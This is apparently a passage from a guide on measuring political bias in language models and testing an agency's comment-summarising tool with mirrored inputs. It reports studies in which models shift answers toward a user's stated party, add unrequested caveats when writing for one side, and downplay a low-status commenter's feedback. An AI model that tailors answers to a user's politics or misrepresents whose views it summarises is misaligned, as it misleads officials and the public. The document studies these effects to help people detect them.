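A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel took the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most and added one sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised the share only to 85–93%, and claiming to be an academic researcher made almost no difference. When asked which answer the unnamed user of the standard test wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the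 time.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure what a model infers about who is asking. The shift toward Republicans is strong evidence for this, but the small effect of the progressive user is weaker evidence because models that start near the Democratic end have little room to move further. A comment tool's prompt could likewise suggest which answer the user expects if it names the agency or describes the permit's aims.

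Assigning the model a character has a similar effect. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Compass as 200,000 invented people. The smaller models' answers covered 14–35% of the chart and those of the largest covered up to 49%, so the assigned characters shifted the larger models' answers more.

The language of the questions can also change the answers, though not in a consistent direction. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier Wahl-O-Mat study, most models took firmer positions in German than in English. One model that Exler and colleagues later tested answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found the left lean particularly in English and other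 languages with plenty of training text. In Barmettler's referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages 98% of the time, and Mistral 50% of the time. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. These differences are a reason for an agency that expects comments in Spanish to test its model in Spanish.

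Refusals are easy to mistake for moderation. A model that answered "neutral" to every Wahl-O-Mat statement would get 50% agreement with any party that took a firm position on all of them. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, tried to measure refusal and lean separately with item response theory, a method from educational testing that scores the respondent and the questions together. The probability that a model avoids a given question is

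P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's general tendency to avoid political questions, *b* is the level of that tendency at which it avoids this question half the time, and *a* is how sharply the question separates cautious models from outspoken ones. If *a* is 2 and a model's *θ* is one unit above *b*, it will avoid the question 88% of the time. A second calculation estimates the lean from the answers that remain.

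In a pilot study by Wachter and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 avoided answering 92.55% of the time when given 105 statements about American politics, and a very small Llama model did so 55% of the time. They conclude that earlier studies exaggerated the lean by forcing models to answer. That fairly describes what users of those old models would have seen, but it is less reassuring for an agency, because a model that takes no side on a questionnaire can still write a slanted summary.

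Refusal also remains common in some current models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's referendum questions when given only a short German summary, but 13% when given the full booklet. Testers should report the refusal rate next to the lean score and not count refusals as neutral answers.

A moderate total can also hide strong views on single issues. Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, and many of the models landed between the two parties. Their votes were scattered, and the text of a bill often does not reveal which party supports it, which may explain the moderate totals. On the voter survey, which separated the issues, Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong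 Democrat and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and climate, but on gun control most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans, so the answers about guns are more useful than the total for the gun docket.

### Where the lean comes from

Post-training is the best-supported explanation for this lean. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the voter survey to three models before and after post-training, on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about 4. Qwen 2.5 moved 3.4 points left, Falcon 3 moved 2.9 and Llama 3.1 moved 1.0, and all three ended close to strong Democrats. Llama moved least because it started at −1.73. Faulborn and colleagues also found a leftward shift in three families of open models.

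Pretrained models are bad at answering questionnaires, which weakens these comparisons. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model because its pretrained version always chose the first option. A pretrained model's score near the centre can therefore reflect muddled answers rather than balanced ones, and post-training may partly bring out a lean that was already there.

It is also unclear which part of post-training is responsible. Researchers often suspect human feedback. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's tuned models, who were liberal, educated and well-off, resembled the raters OpenAI had reported using. They could not check this against the raters for the models they tested, and a tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, did not shift toward these groups. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of human-feedback training and found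 no strong effect on whose opinions their model matched, though they compared countries rather than parties.

The evidence for training text as the main cause is weaker. Exler and colleagues consider it a reasonable guess but did not test it. Barmettler argues against it because Chinese and Western models gave such similar answers in German. That similarity is suggestive, but the companies may well have trained on many of the same German web pages. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* shows at least that text can move a lean. Additional training on left-coded material moved GPT-4.1 further left on the Compass, and right-coded material cancelled or reversed its lean. But this training came after the model was finished, so it does not show where the original lean came from.

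A third proposal is that rewarding models for truthful answers moves them left. This could happen if the facts used in training more often contradict claims popular on the right, or if the people who chose those facts leaned left themselves. The comparisons of models before and after post-training cannot test this idea, because they do not separate the effect of rewarding truth from the effects of everything else that happens at that stage.

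## Measuring a model's lean in its free-form answers

People usually ask chatbots for essays, speeches or plain answers, and seldom ask them to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". A model's written answer can differ from the option it selects on a questionnaire, as GPT-3.5's did on about a third of the Political Compass statements. A tool that summarizes public comments also writes prose, so tests of free-form writing resemble its task more closely than questionnaires do. These tests are harder to score because the scorer has to determine which way each text leans. Researchers have used members of the public, word counts and, most often, a *judge model*, which is a language model or trained classifier that scores another model's output.

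### Asking readers from both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers head to head and judge their slant, without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 judgements, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, readers saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

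One of those answers argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" but did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Readers placed it on the left. According to Stanford GSB, when the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Readers found such answers less biased and better.

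This evidence is persuasive because readers from both parties saw a left slant. If only Republicans had seen one, the result might have reflected their own politics. Even so, readers judge an answer against their own idea of the centre, and they can fail to notice when it leaves out an argument they have never heard. The method is also slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

### Comparing a model's words with the parties' words

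Counting words removes the reader's opinion from the scoring. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, picked 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in the US Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases". The models then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and the analysis compared how often they used each term with how often each party did:

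score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical. If a term has share *p* in one text and *q* in the other, and *m* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ × the sum over all terms of [*p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)]

Suppose there are only two terms. Democrats use "gun violence" 80% of the time and "tax increases" 20%, Republicans do the reverse, and a model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. The model's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans. Its score is the first minus the second, or −0.09, and the minus sign means it writes more like a Democrat.

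All the chat models that Rozado tested leaned Democratic, and models that had only been pretrained did too, but less strongly. As a check, the same word counts on a million news articles from 48 outlets correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' politics. But a model trained to be right-wing used Republican terms only slightly more than Democratic ones. One possible reason is that phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than phrases such as "balanced budget". If so, this method would place even neutral writing left of centre.

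Word counts would be misleading for the gun docket too. An accurate summary of the 80 supporters' comments would presumably contain "gun violence" many times, because supporters often use that phrase. The count would be meaningful only when compared with a count of the same terms in the comments.

Rankings of models also depend on the method. Rozado ranked 20 models by combining the word counts with questionnaires, a judge model's ratings of policy recommendations, and the tone of texts about 290 public figures. Two Gemini 1.5 models came out as the most biased. A few months later, Westwood's readers rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral. The two projects may have tested different versions, but buyers who each read only one of the reports could have drawn opposite conclusions.

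### Thousands of ordinary writing requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the *IssueBench* test from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative form ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Combining every form of each issue with every template gives 212 × 3 × 3,916, or about 2.49 million requests, of which they used roughly a quarter.

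A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted each response into one of six classes: only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The team compared its labels with their own hand labels for 500 responses. Its accuracy score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Most errors were mix-ups between "only" and "mostly", and the judge almost never mistook a response in favour for one against.

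The eight models tested, all from late 2024, behaved much alike. With neutral requests, GPT-4o-mini gave the same class of response at least half the time on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those 180 that response took a side. Few people would object to some of these positions, on issues such as domestic violence and the Holocaust. GPT-4o-mini was usually neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, two issues on which Americans disagree.

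To see whether such stances followed party lines, Röttger and colleagues took 20 of the issues on which visitors to the website iSideWith had voted yes or no. They scored voters and models on each issue by subtracting the share against from the share in favour, so a model that wrote 60% of its texts in favour, 10% against and 30% neutral would score +0.5. On average, the models were about 0.3 away from Democratic voters and 0.8 away from Republican voters, and they were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On the death penalty, the models were further left than the Democrats, scoring about −0.5 compared with the Democrats' nearly even split (−0.04). These voters chose to visit the site, so they may not represent their parties, and 20 issues are too few to give a model an overall score with much confidence.

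The positive and negative requests are more relevant to public comments, because they require the model to write for a view that may not be its default. GPT-4o-mini usually complied with requests to write in favour on 167 issues and with requests to write against on 197. On 77 issues, however, it typically added unrequested drawbacks to its favourable texts. The more often it wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely critical ones on request (correlation −0.65).

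A summary of the 120 opponents' comments on the gun permit is also written on behalf of one side. If the model adds "although permits may reduce suicides", it attributes to the opponents a concession they never made. The correlation is only a warning that this could happen. It covers all 212 issues, including racism and murder, where any decent model should have a strong default, and it could be weaker on ordinary policy disputes.

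### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, running from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version complains of an invasion. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, looked for five faults in each answer:

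- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- giving political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other without being asked to;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o, which the British government's Consult tool used in 2025, scored 0.107. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity did not score 0, so small scores are hard to interpret.

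The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. Many public comments are as angry as the charged questions, which is a reason to test a comment tool on angry text from both sides. These results do not show that the tool will fail, because summarising an angry comment is a different task from answering an angry question.

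OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare in ordinary use. The company chose the standard, wrote the questions and supplied the judge. The overall score doesn't show which side a biased answer favoured.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to paired requests from opposing political sides. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The requests were for persuasive essays, stories, jokes, assessments of evidence and other kinds of text. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each pair on whether both requests got equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A pair would score low if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

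By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic scored refusals and mentions of opposing views separately. Llama 4 refused most often (9%), and Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often (46%). In a 2026 update, Anthropic gave even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most scores are so close to 100% that the test no longer distinguishes well between good models.

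Because a Claude model judged the answers, Anthropic repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-5 as the judge. The two judges agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This suggests the judging is consistent, but two models trained on similar text could miss the same problems. They disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as failures. An agency that wants equal effort for both sides should prefer Claude's stricter standard.

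These scores also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The Claude models ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, which tells them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. A government tool normally connects to a model through an API, a software interface that doesn't include the consumer app's instructions. An agency therefore can't assume that a model in its own tool will score the 95% it scored in the test.

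### Why the 2026 results disagree

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models and sorted the arguments in their answers into left and right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most of the models favoured the left. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Arya, a model from the right-wing platform Gab, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers, even though Gab advertises its "conservative principles". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

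Four months later, a press release from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), seemed to contradict this. It was based on *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), who combined 107 proposals from the Swedish election campaign, such as adopting the euro or lowering taxes, with 77 of the IssueBench templates in Swedish. With three framings and six models, this produced 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the responses into the six IssueBench classes, and the team had not yet finished checking its classifications against human coders.

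The two projects tested models from the same five companies, though only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 were certainly the same version in both:

| Developer's model | *Post*: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Bruinsma and colleagues: issues with mostly neutral texts, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 9 |
| Google | 7% | 43 |

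OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. Length is a likely reason. The *Post* limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. The Swedish texts could run to several hundred words. A 30-word answer has room for only an argument or two, so a model with a mild preference may give only the argument for the side it favours. Gemini's answers show that both sides can fit, but a model has to prioritise including them. Comment tools write both theme labels of a few words and final reports of several pages, so a model that is balanced in the report could still be one-sided in the labels.

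The wording of the Swedish requests also matters. Bruinsma and colleagues give "why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral request, though it asks only for the case in favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when given these "neutral" requests. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which the most conservative parties want. A model that supports whatever proposal it receives will look centrist once its scores on left-wing and right-wing proposals are averaged, even though none of its texts is moderate.

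The study's measure of closeness to the parties has a similar problem. The study scores each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, 1 or 2, then averages the gap between the party and the model across proposals. A model that writes perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so it would be 1.5 away from any party, left-wing or right-wing, that answers half the proposals with 1 or −1 and half with 2 or −2. The real gaps, across six models and eight parties, run from 1.45 to 1.92. The Social Democrats were closest to every model, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

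In the press release from Chalmers University of Technology, Bruinsma says the models often land near the centre of Swedish politics. The results support only the weaker claim that the models had no detectable favourite among the parties. They could get that result by writing balanced text, by agreeing with everyone, or by leaning left on some issues and right on others. As Bruinsma and colleagues point out, the Swedish centre is also further left than the American one, so the same text could count as centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States.

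Grok differed from the other models on some questions in ways that average scores don't explain. It scored 1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03, and it opposed a third legal gender. In the *Post*'s results, Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though more of its answers leaned left than right.

A third project, at Princeton University, tested whether ChatGPT's political answers change with the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT using the accounts of 160 Americans in five states in the last days before the midterm elections. Each account received the same questions four times, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two judge models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated every answer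 from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without being shown which answers had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. They measured the gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the gap between two answers with the same memory setting. The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average.) With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party.

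That average is small, but single answers could move much further. One Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the version with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained such a recommendation. The researchers call these results preliminary.

This is compatible with the *Post*'s finding, because memory could move Democrats' answers to the left and Republicans' answers to the right, as it did here, whatever the model's overall lean. The effect is much smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found when users announced their party in the question. A comment tool that uses an API has no memory of the official who runs it. If officials paste comments into their personal ChatGPT accounts, though, memory might affect the output, and two colleagues could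 get slightly different summaries of the same docket.

### Choosing a test for a comment tool

An agency with time for only one of these tests should use Anthropic's paired requests, but on its own topic and with its own settings. Comparing two answers avoids having to define the political centre, the point on which the American and Swedish results differed. It also tests the skill a summariser needs most, putting a case well regardless of the model's own lean.

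For the gun permit, a tester could write 50 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair asking for the best case in favour and the other for the best case against. All the requests should use the same API and standing instructions as the comment tool, and half the pairs should ask for one sentence and half for a page. The tester would then compare how many distinct arguments, unrequested caveats and refusals the model gave for each side. The tester should report which side the model served worse, which the totals from OpenAI and Anthropic do not show. A judge model from a different company can do most of the scoring, provided that a few supporters and opponents of the permit read a sample and agree with its scores.

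Even equal results on all 50 pairs wouldn't show whether political lean affects a model's summaries of public comments, because in all of these tests the model supplies the arguments itself. A comment tool has to find arguments in other people's letters, keep track of how many people made each one, and add nothing. Since none of the tests gives the model comments to summarize, they can't detect a summary that omits the hunters' complaint about the $200 fee or describes 120 opponents as "some residents".

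## Testing summaries with mirrored inputs

One set of comments is not enough to show whether a model slants its summaries. If a summary of the gun docket gives the opponents 8 points less than their proportional share, the model may favour the permit, but it may also underrepresent any majority or keep more from long letters. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with news. Three AI browsers weakened partisan stances unevenly, so the researchers read 20 articles and 60 summaries by hand to check whether the cause was bias in the tools or the way the articles had expressed those stances.

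A tester can rule out many such explanations with a *mirrored input*, a second input identical to the first except that the political sides are swapped. A model that treats both sides alike should produce mirrored summaries. The tester can swap the comments' supposed authors, the politicians they name or the stances they take, and each swap tests something different.

### Changing only the supposed author

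An *attribution swap* changes only the name or description of a comment's author. For the gun docket, a tester could add "I am a registered Republican" to one copy of a comment and "I am a registered Democrat" to another. Any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the label. The swap cannot show whether the model treats arguments for the permit better than arguments against it, because both copies make the same argument.

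The experiment by Kim and colleagues on 182 federal comments is the swap test closest to an agency's task. The researchers first used software to remove signs of the real author, but it made so many mistakes that they checked every comment by hand. They then opened each comment with a sentence giving a name and an occupation, and signed it with the same name. They used 16 names, two for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and paired each name with two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor, to make 32 identities. The baseline was a version with no identity.

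To score how much meaning a summary kept, they used software that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists. All eight models kept less of the street vendor's comments, but the difference was small. On average, those summaries were about 1% less similar to the original, and their reading level was 0.7 school grades lower. The similarity gap ranged from roughly 0.9% for Google's models to 1.3% for Anthropic's. It appeared in both dockets, under two other prompts, and regardless of which name was paired with the occupation.

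A small average difference can hide bad individual cases. One model summarised a comment to the EPA in detail when the comment had no author. When the same comment came from a street vendor, the summary described the commenter as having given no further substantive feedback. An official who read only that summary would have had no reason to read the comment itself.

The inconsistent effects of race seem to have come from particular names rather than from race itself. Three of the four Asian names changed the summaries well more than average, while the fourth, Hung Nguyen, had about an average effect. When the researchers analysed each name separately, their estimates for race changed by 40% to 3,000%, while their estimates for occupation did not change. A tester who varies party should therefore use several wordings of each label, such as "lifelong Republican" and "Republican volunteer",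 because a single wording could produce an effect that has little to do with party.

Kim and colleagues left party out of both their pilot and their main experiment. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a 2025 abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, did include political affiliation. It describes a test on 10,000 federal comments and reports from "initial testing" that "framing shifts by political affiliation". It does not give the size or direction of the shift, so an agency can conclude very little from it about how a model would treat Republicans' and Democrats' comments.

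Party labels do affect models in other tasks. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. When the researchers attributed the same motion to different parties, the models showed a bias against right-wing conservative parties. Most of these models were small, and all are now old.

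In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) asked an open OpenAI model to play 791 invented people and judge 1,075 social media posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. The model saw each post once without an author and once under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support), naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal of the radical right lowered it by 0.19. They also cite earlier work in which a party cue changed how models labelled a statement's sentiment. But the effect on summaries could be much smaller, because summarising does not prompt a model to take sides the way voting and role-play do.

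### Exchanging the politicians named in the text

When comments mention politicians, a tester can swap those names instead. Zhou and Tan did this with news articles in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), testing four summarising programs older than ChatGPT. They took 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. In each article they replaced one man's name with the other's, then compared the summaries of the two versions.

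The three programs that wrote their own sentences named Trump less often than Biden when summarizing the same article. They also used the word "administration" less often with Trump, which can make a government's policy look like one man's doing. The summaries differed most when the article was mainly about the politician.

Zhou and Tan rightly decline to call these summaries "anti-Trump". Leaving out a president's name helps him when the news is bad. Most of the programs also gave Biden the title "Vice President" more often than they gave it to Trump, even in articles from 2021, when Biden was president. Outdated knowledge about the two men explains that better than a preference between them. With more than 240,000 articles, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The paper gives the direction and significance of most differences, but readers have to turn to the published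 code for their sizes.

Swapping names can also make a true article false. Articles about Trump's impeachment were among those whose summaries changed most when Biden's name replaced his, and a model might summarize such an article poorly because it contradicts what the model has learned.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using sentences that could be about anyone. One says that financial disclosures revealed undisclosed business ties, so the correct label is the same whichever politician is named. They inserted the names of 984 politicians into about a thousand sentences for each task and had 16 models classify the results. The models gave right-wing politicians worse labels than left-wing ones. Such simple sentences are suitable for testing classification, but a comment tool has to summarise whole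 letters.

In the gun docket, swapping the governors' names would turn an opponent who calls a Democratic governor a coward into one who calls a Republican governor a coward. The test would show whether the model treats insults differently depending on the governor's party. It would not show how the model treats opponents of the permit, because both versions oppose it. The tester should also check that the model can identify each politician's party. Yeste and colleagues asked their model for each leader's party 20 times, and it answered correctly every time.

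### Exchanging the stances

A full exchange rewrites every comment to argue for the other side, so 120 opponents and 80 supporters of the permit become 120 supporters and 80 opponents. This is the hardest of the three designs to build, but it is the only one that tests whether a model reports arguments for and against the permit equally well.

The tester begins with real comments, ideally from an earlier docket on a similar proposal. The sample should keep the short, angry and rambling ones, because the tool will have to summarise comments like these. The mirrored set should have the same number of form letters as the original, so the 45 letters from the gun club become 45 from a gun-safety group.

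The next step is to write a mirrored version of each comment, with the same length, anger and amount of evidence as the original. "Six weeks for a permit is an insult to every law-abiding owner in this county" might become "Six minutes to buy a gun is an insult to every grieving family in this county". A language model can draft most of these, but it should not just negate each sentence. If a supporter writes that suicides fell after a neighbouring state introduced permits, the mirrored opponent cannot truthfully write that they rose.

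Sparacino, Toni and Dejl faced this problem in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), when they reversed arguments to train a search tool. They told Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to accept the facts in an argument but deny that they supported the conclusion. The mirrored opponent would then write that suicides did fall next door, but for other reasons. About 59% of the distinct words in a pair of original and reversed arguments appeared in both, compared with 9% for ordinary pairs. In a summary test, however, a fair summary might give the mirrored opponent less space, because the supporter offers evidence and the opponent only answers it.

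People should then check the mirrored comments. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), a study of online discussions, three annotators judged whether each of 540 rewritten messages followed its instruction, fitted the conversation and kept the same target. For the gun docket, a supporter and an opponent of the permit should also judge whether each rewritten comment is as convincing as the original.

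The same research used plain paraphrases as a control, and a summary test needs them too. Without them, the tester compares human-written comments with model-written ones, and the summariser may treat the two differently. The model that drafts the mirrored comments should therefore also paraphrase the originals without changing their stance.

The tester must then run the summariser on both inputs with the same model version, standing instructions and settings as the agency's own tool. Matching comments should appear in the same order in both inputs. The tester should write down these settings and the scoring rule before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing a result.

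A tester needs to compare many summaries of the original input with many summaries of its mirror. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that running a model again on the same input may produce the change the tester is looking for. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero does not remove the need for repeated runs. In the pilot by Kim and colleagues, all the models ran at zero, yet at most 44% of a model's outputs were identical word for word across five runs, and for some models none were.

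Finally, the scorer must not know which input each summary came from. A summary that begins "most commenters supported the permit" reveals its input, so it is better to split the summaries into sentences, shuffle the sentences and have the scorer mark each one as reporting supporters, opponents or neither. A judge model can do much of the scoring if the tester checks whether its errors favour one side. The tester then counts the words in each side's sentences.

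### Separating slant from the majority effect

Suppose the average results for the gun docket are as follows:

| Input | Larger side | Its share of the comments | Its share of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | opponents | 60% | 52% |
| Mirror | supporters | 60% | 64% |

Two things could move the larger side away from 60%. One is the *majority effect*, the tendency of a summary to over- or understate whichever view is more common, regardless of its politics. Call it *m*. The other is slant toward supporters of the permit, which we can call *s*. Slant lowers the larger side's share in the original, where that side is the opponents, and raises it in the mirror:

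60 + *m* − *s* = 52

60 + *m* + *s* = 64

Adding the equations gives 120 + 2*m* = 116, so *m* is −2. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2*s* = 12, so *s* is 6. The model takes 2 points from whichever side is larger and adds 6 points to supporters of the permit. A tester would have reported a slant of 8 points using only the original, or 4 using only the mirror.

The value of *s* is the same under the proportional and equal standards. The equal standard replaces 60 with 50 in both equations, so *m* becomes 8 and *s* is still 6. An agency that cannot settle on a standard can still use a mirror to measure slant, though it will need a standard to decide whether the majority effect is a fault.

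In this design, *m* includes more than the size of the larger group, because each comment keeps its length and tone when its stance changes. If the 80 original supporters wrote long letters, the 80 opponents in the mirror have long letters too, so any advantage from length is counted in *m* and does not affect *s*.

A tester can measure the effect of size more directly by using real comments without rewriting them. One input would contain comments from 72 opponents and 48 supporters, and the other would reverse those numbers, so the majority is again 60% in both. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) describes similar experiments on tweets, varying the proportions of left- and right-leaning posts. In the tester's design, supporters write the longer letters in both inputs, so the advantage of length counts toward *s*. If both designs give an *s* of about 6,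 letter length and flaws in the rewriting are both unlikely explanations.

The equations also assume that the slant is equally strong in both inputs. Two equations with two unknowns like these always have a solution, even when this assumption is wrong. A third input with 100 comments on each side provides a check. It has no majority, so supporters should get about 56% of the summary. A result far from that would mean the simple sum does not describe the model.

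### How far the result reaches

Suppose the tester made 25 summaries of each input, and the shares varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of each average, which measures how far it is likely to be off by chance, is 5/√25, or 1 point. Slant is half the difference between the two averages, so its standard error is

½ × √(1² + 1²) = 0.71

and the 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or about 6 ± 1.4. A slant between 4.6 and 7.4 points toward the supporters is therefore consistent with these runs.

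This interval covers only run-to-run noise on one set of comments. Generating 250 summaries of each input would shrink it to about ±0.4, but would not show how the model handles comments on a bypass, or even other comments on guns. To draw a general conclusion, the tester has to repeat the test on other proposals.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, warns against counting repeated answers to one question as independent evidence. It gives a standard formula from survey research for the information lost:

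design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of results per topic, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same topic. If a tester has 10 topics with 25 results each and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 13, so the 250 results carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. The true standard error is √13, or about 3.6, times the naive estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for such clusters could more than triple the standard error on popular tests of language models.

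*GYROval* also cites a common rule that the usual correction needs about 50 clusters, which here would mean 50 proposals. Few agencies could build 50 mirrored dockets. In a smaller test, an agency can instead calculate the average slant for each proposal and check how consistently the averages lean to the same political side. If a model had no overall tendency, all ten averages in a ten-proposal test would lean the same way only about once in 500 tests.

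The choice of proposals matters as much as their number. A model that favours supporters of a proposed gun permit may lean left, or it may favour whoever supports a proposal, as chat models seemed to do in the Swedish writing test. To distinguish the two, the tester also needs proposals that the right supports, such as one to abolish an existing permit. If the model gives extra space to the permit's supporters when the proposal is to create it and to its opponents when the proposal is to abolish it, the model favours whoever wants the change rather than a political side.

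### When the two versions do not match

A mirrored test can fail when the exchanged version is harder to believe. In the Spanish experiment, for example, a post that speaks for the government is plausible only under Sánchez's name. Yeste and colleagues used a list of keywords to find such cases. It flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one leader's name, though it missed many others. Naming the true author lowered support by 0.07 or 0.09, and using an implausible name lowered it by 0.15 or 0.23, depending on how they had described the invented people. The comparison is rough because the implausible cases involved different posts. Still, some of what looks like hostility to a politician may be a reaction to a post that makes no sense under that politician's name.

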